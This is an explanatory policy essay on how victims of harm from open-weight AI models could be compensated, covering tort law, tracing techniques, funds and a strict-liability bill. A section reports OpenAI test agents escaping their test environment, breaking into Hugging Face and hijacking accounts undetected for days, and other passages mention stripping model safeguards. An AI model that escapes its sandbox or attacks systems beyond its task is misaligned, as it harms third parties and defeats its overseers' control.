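# Compensating Victims of Harm from Untraceable Open-Weight AI Models

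## Who is harmed, who is responsible and who could pay

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight AI model. If someone uses a copy to harm another person, the victim's usual legal remedy is to sue the wrongdoer. That remedy fails if the victim cannot identify the wrongdoer or the wrongdoer has no money. Governments have sometimes filled the same gap elsewhere, for example after hit-and-run crashes, with a fund that pays victims directly. For AI, the open questions are who should pay into such a fund, what victims should have to prove, and whether the fund would affect developers' decisions to release weights.

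### The pensioner's case

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a text-to-speech model and publishes its weights on a public website. A stranger downloads them and rents a computer from a cloud provider to fine-tune the model, which means training it further. The stranger uses a few minutes of a young man's speech, copied from videos he posted online, so that the model imitates his voice. The young man's grandmother, a pensioner, then gets a call from a voice she takes for his, saying he is in trouble and needs $10,000 today. She sends the money to an account opened under a false name, and an hour later the account is empty.

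Her loss is small by American figures. PPC Land reports that the FBI received 3,143 AI-related complaints from people aged 60 and over in 2025, with losses of about $352 million, out of $893 million for all ages. The average for the older group was roughly $112,000 a complaint, though a few very large frauds could be raising it. These figures cover all AI-related fraud and don't separate out thefts that used open-weight models. Americans reported $20.9 billion in fraud losses of all kinds that year, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, which adds that the true total is probably far higher because so many victims never report.

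Six actors appear in the pensioner's story, and each controls something different.

| Actor | In the example | What this actor controls |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | The company that trained the speech model | The training data, the safeguards at release, and whether to release the weights at all |
| Hosting site | The website that offers the download | Whether its own copy stays up |
| Cloud provider | The firm that rents out the computer | Whom it accepts as a customer and whom it cuts off |
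| Modifier | The stranger, while fine-tuning | How the altered copy behaves |
| Deployer | The stranger, while making the call | What the copy does, and to whom |
| Victim | The pensioner | Whether to believe the call and send the money |

The stranger is both modifier and deployer here, but these can easily be different people. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, reports that thousands of versions of open-weight models with every safeguard removed are already on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. A thief who uses one needs no skill at fine-tuning, and whoever fine-tuned it never hears of the victim. Modifiers may also mean no harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for something else. No cloud provider is involved if the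 stranger's own computer is powerful enough.

Many harms from open-weight models have an obvious defendant. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the patient knows which firm to sue first, even though the American developer's responsibility remains unsettled. The pensioner has no such firm to sue, only a voice on the telephone and an account number to go on.

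Attention therefore shifts to companies that can be identified. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would make commercial intermediaries (distributors, hosting platforms, cloud providers and fine-tuning services) liable for foreseeable harm when safeguards are defective or missing. The bank that held the false account is another candidate, though it has nothing to do with AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, says it is unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

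### Why nobody can recall a release

Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Producing them is the expensive part of building a model, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let people use the model through a website, an app or an API (which lets other companies' software send requests to the model). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model this way without giving them the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online.

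A company that keeps a model's weights can still act against misuse after release. As Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, it can watch for suspicious requests, check who its customers are, look out for attempts to train the safeguards away and shut accounts down, though he calls these protections decidedly imperfect. If the stranger had cloned the grandson's voice through the company's own service, there would probably be an account, a payment and a record of what the stranger typed, which would give the victim's lawyer somewhere to start. When the weights are downloaded instead, the developer has no such records and can't monitor use or cut it off, and anyone with a little technical skill can remove the safeguards that came with the file.

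The developer also cannot recall a model after releasing it. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that a determined person can still get the model from someone who saved it or posted it elsewhere. If the developer publishes a corrected version, anyone with the original can keep using it.

Microsoft went through this in 2025 with a speech model similar to the one in the example. On 25 August, it released VibeVoice-TTS, which can produce up to 90 minutes of speech with four different speakers. Eleven days later, on 5 September, Microsoft announced in the project notes for *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not say what those ways were. By then users had already posted a backup copy, and the model remained available from people unconnected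 to Microsoft.

Licence terms do little to fill the gap. A developer can forbid impersonation in the licence, but breaching a contract will hardly deter someone planning a fraud. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose models Chinese military researchers allegedly used even though the licence prohibited military use.

Open release has benefits too, and these harms don't make it a mistake. Researchers can examine the whole model, smaller firms can adapt models they could never afford to train, speakers of less common languages get tools that no large company would build for them, and users with sensitive data can keep it on their own machines. A compensation scheme that deterred developers from releasing harmless models would harm the people who would have benefited from them, though those people would be harder to count.

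### What a damages claim requires

To get her $10,000 back through the courts, the pensioner has to prove a tort, meaning a wrong for which the law lets one person claim money from another. The standard version, which Fathom, an AI-policy group, sets out, is that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused her an injury. In practice she needs five things:

- a defendant she can name;
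- a ground of liability, such as a breach of duty;
- causation, a link between what the defendant did and what happened to her;
- a loss of a kind the law compensates;
- money, or insurance, from which the defendant can pay.

Most of that list is easy to prove against the stranger. Deliberate fraud is clearly a wrong, it clearly caused the loss, and the loss is a definite sum. But the victim does not know who the stranger is, and even if she finds out, there may well be no money to collect. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) compares compulsory insurance to the cover that drivers must carry. Such insurance would help pay the victim if the deployer were a business, but fraudsters do not take out policies.

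The pensioner can find the original developer, and the company can pay, but she needs a legal ground for making it do so. The two main grounds are negligence and strict liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was, and its best-known form covers commercial sellers of defective products. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that American courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. The pensioner would then have to show that the developer was careless in its testing, its safeguards or its decision to release the model, while the industry is still working out what careful practice looks like.

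The pensioner's loss is also purely financial, and negligence law covers such losses only in narrow circumstances. According to the legal publication Lawfare, a developer owes a general duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, but that duty protects against harm to their bodies and property. Under current law, she would have a better case against the developer if the caller had talked her into hurting herself. Ramakrishnan gives an example close to her actual case, in which a careless developer's AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer, and nobody is liable under existing doctrine. He thinks courts should close this gap.

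Causation is also a problem, because the stranger could have used another voice model if this one had stayed private. The developer may argue that she was careless too, since she sent the money without ringing her grandson first. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a person who bears even one per cent of the fault recovers nothing in negligence (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). Most other states reduce the award, and many of them refuse it once her share of the fault reaches about half.

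Few people harmed through AI currently receive compensation. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found compensation in 65 of the recorded AI incidents it examined, or 6.13 per cent. AI companies paid in 53 of the 65. Many of the other incidents may have involved no loss that a court would compensate, so the percentage does not show how often valid claims fail. The payers were overwhelmingly identifiable companies, and the pensioner has no such company to claim against.

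### Compensation and deterrence

Liability is meant to compensate victims for their losses and to deter harm, since people who expect to pay for harm take more care to prevent it. A successful lawsuit does both, because the victim's money comes from the person who could have been more careful. A fund separates the two aims, because the money comes from another source.

Suppose the speech company could prevent fifty thefts of $10,000 each by adding a $200,000 safeguard. If the company has to repay the victims, it will add the safeguard to avoid a $500,000 bill. If a government fund repays them out of general taxation instead, the victims still get their money back, but the company saves $200,000 by leaving the safeguard out, and taxpayers lose $500,000. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. *Acting with AI* (2026) raises the same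 worry about insurance for AI agents, which settles who pays without settling who was responsible, or why.

The example assumes, though, that the developer would otherwise have had to pay. If the law gives victims no good claim against the developer and nobody can find the stranger, there is very little deterrence for a fund to weaken. The pensioner gains $10,000 and the developer behaves as it did before. Moral hazard is therefore a much stronger objection to a fund that replaces liability than to one that pays victims who could not otherwise recover damages.

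Developers can reduce the risk of harm even though modifiers can strip out safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. A developer can also test what a model does without its safeguards, and keep the weights private if the results are bad. Developers make these decisions before release, so the prospect of paying compensation would have to influence them by then.

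A fund can preserve some deterrence through recourse, its right to recover from the wrongdoer what it paid the victim. The fund pays the pensioner at once and takes over the search for the stranger, which it can pursue for longer and with better lawyers than she could. The stranger owes the fund the $10,000 if the search succeeds, but otherwise the right is worth nothing and whoever finances the fund bears the cost.

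The available designs fall into three groups. Last-resort funds pay only when the responsible person is unknown, uninsured or insolvent, as with hit-and-run drivers. No-fault schemes pay for a defined kind of injury without proof of wrongdoing, even if there is a solvent company to sue. Haykel calls them a "net", in contrast to the "stick" of liability. Levies are compulsory charges on a group of firms or activities that finance a fund.

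Which injuries a compensation scheme covers can matter as much as whether victims must prove fault. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue sketches a no-fault statute for the United States modeled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits, claims decided by officials instead of juries, and no right to sue in state courts for the harm it covers. His argument concerns physical harm, so the pensioner would apparently get nothing. A last-resort fund for victims of unidentified fraudsters would suit her better if it covered financial loss.

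A levy raises money for compensation, while last-resort funds and no-fault schemes set rules for who can receive it, so a legislature can combine a levy with either. It could charge developers, hosting sites or cloud providers to compensate people like the pensioner, or fund the same payments from taxes. The choice affects deterrence as well as fairness. A flat fee charges careful and careless developers the same amount, but a charge that rises with the harm each payer is likely to cause again gives the speech company a reason to buy its $200,000 safeguard.

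## Why the person responsible often cannot be found or cannot pay

A victim with a good claim can still end up with nothing. She may never learn who harmed her, or she may find that the person lives where her own courts have no power. Even if the person is identified and lives within the courts' jurisdiction, they may have no money to pay her.

The remedy depends on why the victim can't collect. If the wrongdoer is unknown, better records help to identify them, and American courts let a victim sue a "John Doe" and then demand records from a bank or cloud provider that might contain the real name. Identifying the wrongdoer isn't enough if they are in a country that won't enforce the judgment. The victim then needs another defendant closer to home, or property of the wrongdoer's that a local court can seize. If the wrongdoer is broke, the money has to come from someone else, such as an insurer,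 a richer defendant or a fund.

One victim can also face all three problems in turn. Suppose a court orders the bank that held the false account to hand over its records, and after a year of work the pensioner traces the account to a student abroad who took $200 to open it and passed the money on. The student lives outside the court's jurisdiction and couldn't repay $10,000 anyway, and the pensioner still doesn't know who cloned her grandson's voice.

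### Four links from the harm to a person

Tracing an output to a person takes four steps. Investigators start with the output (a voice, an image or the evidence left by an attack) and must identify the model that produced it, the altered copy of that model, the machine that ran the copy, and the person who controlled the machine. If each step had a hypothetical 70 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, they would reach a person in about 24 per cent of cases. Real success rates would also shrink when multiplied across the four steps.

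A victim does not have to establish every link for every claim. To sue the stranger, the pensioner can ignore the model and trace the payment or the telephone number, as fraud investigators did long before AI. To sue the original developer, she needs to know which model made the voice but not who the stranger is. To sue a modifier, she needs to identify the particular altered copy. Much of the technical work on tracing concerns models and their outputs, so when it succeeds it tends to identify a developer rather than the thief.

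### From the output to a model

Developers can mark what their models produce with a watermark, a faint pattern that software can detect but people don't notice. It may be a slight preference for certain words in text, a small change to the pixels in an image, or a pattern in the sound wave of speech. Developers can also attach a signed record of origin to the file. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes progress on both, including a method for verifying an image's origin after compression and some kinds of editing. It also cites studies in which researchers removed, forged or degraded such marks with fairly simple processing, and concludes that the defences lag behind the attacks.

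A forged watermark may be worse for a victim than a removed one. Removal only deprives her of evidence, but if someone copies one company's watermark onto the output of another company's model, she has evidence against the wrong defendant.

A thief using an open-weight model may not have to attack a watermark. A company that runs its own model can add the mark to each output before sending it to the user, but someone running a downloaded copy can skip that step. Further training can also weaken or remove a mark that the developer built into the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes both points. Some of its authors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

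Software can also look for statistical signs of AI-generated content when there is no watermark. That might help the pensioner's lawyer show that a machine made the voice, but it wouldn't show whose machine or model was used. She did not record the call, so there may be nothing to test.

### From a model to an altered copy

A developer can put a mark in the model itself, hoping that altered copies will carry it too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two main kinds. One is an unusual behaviour that an investigator can test for by sending the model questions. The other is a faint numerical signature spread across the weights, which an investigator can find only by examining the file.

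Researchers can sometimes trace a model's origin without a mark by using "heritage inference", which compares the weights of two models to judge whether one descends from the other. Casper and colleagues cite work that reconstructed a family tree of models from their weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models come from independent training runs. These methods could help settle a dispute between two firms over whether a product contains a particular model.

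They are much less useful to the pensioner, because an investigator needs the suspect copy, or at least a way to send it questions, and the stranger's copy is on a computer that nobody has found. In a case like hers, investigators would have to find the machine before they could examine the model, but she needs the examination to help them find the machine.

The mark would also lead to the wrong person. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model normally gets the same file, so a mark in the weights identifies the developer rather than the downloader. A developer could put a different mark in each download, but it would have to check each downloader's identity, and if someone reposted the file, the mark would point to that person rather than to later users. Developers also struggle to make a mark both hard to remove and hard to notice, according to surveys cited by Casper and colleagues.

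A newer technique, proof of training, lets a developer show cryptographically that it trained a model in a particular way. A hospital could use such a proof to check what its supplier had done to a model, but a fraudster has no reason to supply one.

### From a copy to a machine, and from the machine to a person

Ordinary business records are the best evidence at this stage. If the stranger rents a computer, the cloud provider has records of the account and payment, and perhaps a log of network connections. The hosting site may have a record of which accounts or internet addresses downloaded the model, but for a popular model that list is very long. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, according to Casper and colleagues. The list also would not include people who got a copy elsewhere, such as from one of the dark-web forums that Bengio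 and colleagues mention.

How easily misuse can be traced depends partly on the model's size. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced people and groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Many of those users will rent the hardware and leave records behind. But a small speech model can run on a home computer, where there is no provider to ask. Tracing is therefore likely to work worst for cheap, everyday frauds like the pensioner's.

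Even a complete record identifies only an account holder. Fraudsters open accounts under false names, pay with stolen cards and take over other people's accounts. Cloud providers can make this harder by checking identities, but they can check only their own customers.

AI agents complicate the last link because they can work for hours without anyone at the keyboard. Bengio and colleagues describe proposals for tracking agents by giving each one a secure digital identity that others can verify, giving each running instance its own identifier, and recording in a separate system what the user allowed the agent to do. An investigator with all of this information could learn which agent acted and on whose authority. The proposals are at an early stage, and Bengio and colleagues think it is too soon to say whether they will work at scale.

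Whoever runs a private copy of a model decides whether it carries an identifier. Banks and websites could turn away agents that lack one, which would give honest users a reason to adopt identifiers, but a voice clone on the telephone passes for a person, so nobody checks for one. Bengio and colleagues also warn that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate research and use.

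### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security problems escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The models behind them were not open-weight. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally. A large company owned the agents, ran them on its own systems and kept logs, yet it still took days to discover that they were responsible.

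| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

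Hugging Face, whose business is AI models, had far better evidence than most victims. It had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and used AI to analyse them within hours, but it still could not identify the model involved. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the attacker had used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". (A jailbroken model is one that a user has tricked into ignoring its safeguards.)

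An open-weight model also helped the victim. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, which it could run on its own machines without sending the attacker's data or the stolen credentials to anyone else.

The two companies found the connection by comparing records. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned activity on its own systems, and at first nothing tied it to Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that OpenAI staff then found Hugging Face login credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, it confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also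 found one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside account.

By then Hugging Face had called the FBI. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation who said at least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI realising that its agent was responsible. OpenAI said the account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them. Its later timeline puts the discovery a week after the break-in ended, close to the "nearly a week" in early reports.

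Other victims became known later. A week after OpenAI accepted responsibility, an executive at the cloud company Modal Labs confirmed that the agents had also hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) carried a report that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts as early as May. Outside researchers who had reviewed the activity revealed this about four months after it happened.

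Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, uses the episode to ask who should pay when models cause harm. Hugging Face at least knows whom to ask for compensation. If the agents had run on a private copy of an open-weight model, there might have been no monitoring tool to raise the alarm and no second set of logs to compare. The copy's owner might also have noticed and kept quiet.

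### Documented misuse and the number of altered models

Published accounts of misuse in 2025 and 2026 give more information about the models than about the people who used them. The clearest evidence concerns sexual images of children. Bengio and colleagues and Casper and colleagues both report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such images with AI. This finding does not include how often police identify the person who made an image. A child in one of these images may be able to identify someone who shared it without knowing who made it.

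In the best-known recent cyberattack of this kind, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within a few days in late September and early October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool that ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It is unclear whether the attacker had altered the model or whether investigators have identified anyone. The banks know who made the tool and the model, but the makers may not have known anything about the attack.

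Fraud is harder to document, because someone who hears a cloned voice can't tell which model produced it. There appears to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which investigators traced a fraud to a particular altered open-weight model and then to the thief. Because most victims can't trace the model, we can infer very little from the lack of cases about how often such frauds happen.

Altered models themselves are easier to count, at least when people share them publicly. Casper and colleagues, like the Centre for Future Generations, put the number with disabled safeguards in the thousands, and report that people have tuned others for malicious tasks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face in March 2026. That total includes derivatives of every kind, such as versions adapted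 to a language or a profession, and does not measure harm.

Neither figure includes copies that people altered and kept to themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from the newest model of the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) at a few thousand dollars in computing. The US government's standards institute has called that model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released so far. Casper and colleagues think that even models built to withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning might be compromised within minutes, for tens of dollars. Hosting sites can't easily keep up with the public copies either. Hugging Face, for example, sometimes struggles to identify and remove models that break its rules.

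There is no count of the people who have been harmed by open-weight models and received no compensation. A victim who can't name a defendant usually has no reason to sue and so does not appear in court records, and a police report of fraud will rarely identify the model. A legislature that set up a compensation fund today would have to guess how many claims it would receive.

### Developers abroad

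The House report is mainly about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and the South Korean attack is a side issue in it. The chairs of two House committees published the report in November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. They found that these models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. A company that buys the product may not know that it contains a Chinese model.

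The chairs' more alarming passages are partly advocacy, because their main concern is national security and they want American firms to stop depending on these models. But Tse and colleagues, who include co-authors at one of the Chinese developers the chairs criticise, agree that it is hard to track where an open-weight model spreads or how people use it. Casper and colleagues add that people in different countries often modify and redistribute an open-weight model many times, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable for harm.

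It matters less that a developer is foreign when a local company deploys the model. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the House report's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the coding tool Cursor, which used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. If a customer-service system built on a Chinese model injured an American customer, the customer could sue the American company in an American court. The company might then try to recover its costs from the developer, but the customer would not have to.

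If the pensioner's caller used a Chinese speech model, its developer may be the only AI company she can name. Few lawyers would take her case for $10,000, because she faces obstacles before any court considers whether the developer did something wrong. An American court can hear the case only if the developer has enough connection with the place where she sues, and putting a file online for anyone to download may not be enough. If she wins, she can collect from any property the company has in the United States. If it has too little there, she must ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, and Chinese courts enforce some American judgments but refuse others.

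Victims in other countries have the same difficulty with American developers. The patient in Tran's example can sue the chatbot firm at home but would have to pursue the model's developer in the United States.

A government could require foreign developers to appoint a local representative, or to deposit money against future claims, before they do business in the country. This would give it some leverage over companies that want local customers, but a developer that only posts free weights on a website has much less to lose by ignoring the rule. The House report notes that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which could create American income that a court might seize. Governments can also restrict trade with a foreign developer. Zhipu is already on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what American companies may export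 to it but gives an injured person no right to compensation.

### Wrongdoers without money

A victim may still go unpaid even if the wrongdoer is found in her own city, which solves both of the earlier problems. Suppose the police arrest the stranger, who has taken $10,000 from each of 100 people and spent most of it. If the police recover $50,000 of the $1 million owed and divide it equally, each victim gets $500.

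Honest businesses may be unable to pay too. For example, a small firm with $2 million in assets and $1 million in insurance might fine-tune an open-weight model into an agent that manages its customers' computer systems. If the agent fails and causes $20 million in damage, the customers can recover at most 15% of their losses. Compulsory insurance with a higher limit would narrow that gap.

Agents could make such shortfalls more common by letting one person cause damage on a scale that used to take an organisation. Forlini reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could afford to compensate the victims, but an individual who ran as many agents on rented or stolen computers almost certainly couldn't. A fund that paid the individual's victims could recover little of the money from that person.

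## How far the law can make the original developer pay

The original developer is often the only company that a victim can both identify and collect from. A compensation fund does not have to cover whatever a court makes the developer pay. American victims can already sue developers for negligence, and some scholars and campaigners want strict liability as well. In the European Union, a new product liability law will cover software that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. The pensioner would probably get nothing under any of these rules, though some other victims would do better.

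### Negligence when a stranger misuses the model

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan. Duty, breach and causation are harder to prove when someone other than the developer committed the actual wrong.

People generally have to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, including the risk that somebody else will commit a crime. Judges limit this duty so that it doesn't disrupt ordinary commerce. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check that their customers hold driving licences. But in *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court held that anyone who keeps anthrax must guard against a thief using it to kill. A court would more readily compare anthrax to a model that can help design a virus than to one that reads text aloud.

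Ramakrishnan rejects as indefensible the view of some people in the AI industry that developers should never be liable for what others do with a general-purpose model. He doesn't say exactly how far developers' duty should reach, and he thinks judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early so that fear of lawsuits doesn't keep useful models off the market.

To prove breach, the victim has to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently. Such a developer might have tested the model with its safeguards removed, given trusted researchers access before the public, or kept the weights private. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone when the model clearly malfunctions, as when a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself. That wouldn't help the pensioner, because the speech model worked as designed.

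The victim must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, which is hard when the criminal could have used another model. Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury can infer that the negligence caused it. If a developer skips a test that would have revealed its model's ability to attack hospital networks, and a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital, an injured patient could rely on the same reasoning.

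The patient would still have to show which model the criminal used. Ramakrishnan points out that this is harder after an open release, because the developer has no logs, so the causation rule rewards developers for choosing the riskier kind of release. He thinks negligence law partly offsets this, since a developer that chooses the riskier release without a good reason is more likely to lose in court. But the offset depends on victims getting to court, which they usually can't do without identifying the model.

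Ramakrishnan's proposed reform would only partly solve the separate problem of purely financial losses. He wants courts to recognise a duty not to carelessly release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate torts if a person did them. A customer could then sue if a badly tested sales agent defrauded her without being instructed to. But in the pensioner's case, a person used the model to commit the fraud, and Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty not to enable other people's fraud. He argues, for example, that if a programmer teaches a youth to code and the youth uses the skill to steal online, lawsuits against the teacher should be rare unless the teacher had strong and specific reasons for suspicion. Even if courts adopted his whole proposal, the pensioner would probably lose a case against the speech company.

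### Whether giving the model away helps the developer

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that giving the public something valuable, such as free model weights, is admirable but shouldn't protect a developer from liability for failing to take ordinary care. He traces the assumption that open-source developers are immune from liability back to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits and that American courts have largely abandoned.

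*Tainted Source Code* (Choi 2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood. Common-law courts gave no weight to a donor's charitable motive, but legislatures later gave donors limited protection. For example, American federal law protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent. A legislature could give open-weight developers similar protection, but victims of ordinary negligence would then have to seek compensation from a fund or go without it.

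Free release matters more in American product liability law, which applies only to businesses that sell or commercially distribute products. Ramakrishnan thinks a company that gives away a model to increase demand for its other services has arguably distributed it commercially. Product liability law almost certainly doesn't cover a developer with no such motive. American courts also haven't settled whether software is a product, although a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in 2025. Negligence law covers free releases however these questions are resolved.

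### The argument over strict liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, is the best-known advocate of strict liability for advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If rubble from a blast hits a neighbour, the blaster pays however careful he was, because the law treats blasting as "abnormally dangerous", meaning uncommon and very risky even when done carefully.

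Weil argues that under negligence law, courts ask whether a developer took reasonable precautions, so a victim cannot win compensation if nobody knew how to prevent the model's behaviour. He also thinks victims will struggle to prove that an extra test would have prevented their injury, since nobody can trace in detail why a model did what it did. Under strict liability, they would have to prove only that the model caused the harm.

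Ramakrishnan answers the first complaint with *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. A court could likewise decide that releasing a model's weights was negligent even if no precaution would have made the release safe. His reading of the cases is persuasive, but a victim's claim may still not reach trial, because judges sometimes refuse to hear claims that a company was negligent just for making a product. On causation, he relies on cases like *Zuchowicz*.

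Strict liability is hardest to defend when somebody misuses a model. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. In another example, a university carelessly fine-tunes a company's model for diagnosing rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He doubts that any court would make the original developer pay in either case if the developer had no reason to expect trouble.

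A narrower rule would apply only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Existing case law is a poor fit even for that. Courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. An Oregon court took this view of guns in 1985, in *Burkett v. Freedom Arms*. The same approach would make the person who misused the model strictly liable, but that person is already liable and can't be found. Activities in common use also don't count as abnormally dangerous, at least under the leading modern summary of American tort law, and dangerous abilities may soon be common among AI models. A legislature could override both limits.

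Ramakrishnan's other objections concern benefits that developers can't charge for and harms too large for them to pay for. The second objection matters more to a compensation fund. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can buy basic, advanced or comprehensive safeguards.

| Safeguards | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone else | Developer's expected loss under strict liability |
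|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The figures in the last column are small because the developer can lose no more than the $5 billion it has. Under strict liability, the basic safeguards are its cheapest choice, at $60 million including the expected loss. Comprehensive safeguards would cost it $205 million, although they would be far better for society.

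Negligence law can improve on this. If courts accept the advanced safeguards as reasonable care, a developer that buys them spends $50 million and owes nothing if disaster strikes, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to pay. Ramakrishnan's figures don't support his claim that the developer would also have a significant incentive to buy the comprehensive safeguards. If courts required those, the developer would have to spend an extra $190 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million, so it would do better to keep the basic safeguards and risk bankruptcy.

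Weil would combine strict liability with punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. A developer would pay these damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters, before an actual disaster left it unable to pay.

The choice between strict liability and negligence makes little difference to the victims of a catastrophe. They would share at most $5 billion under strict liability, or 2.5 cents for each dollar lost, and would get nothing under negligence from a developer that had taken reasonable care. Either way, the victims would bear at least $195 billion in losses themselves unless the money came from another source.

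Ramakrishnan sees a case for a government scheme to compensate people injured by AI, especially if AI also causes widespread unemployment. He thinks requiring victims to win a tort case before they could claim would be wasteful, and he isn't sure the scheme should cover only injuries from AI.

### A model bill for catastrophes

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a strict liability bill for American states to adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, and would make developers liable for the catastrophic harm their models caused, however careful they had been.

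The bill applies to companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations and that develop or control a frontier model. It defines a frontier model as one that can handle at least two kinds of intellectual task, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing a catastrophe. The computing threshold applies to the company rather than to each model, so a large developer could be liable for a dangerous model that took much less computing to train. But a company that built an equally dangerous model without ever passing the threshold would not be covered. The draft puts the threshold in brackets, which leaves each state free to choose another.

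Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths, in one event or from one developer's models over 12 months;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, counted the same way;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage over 12 months.

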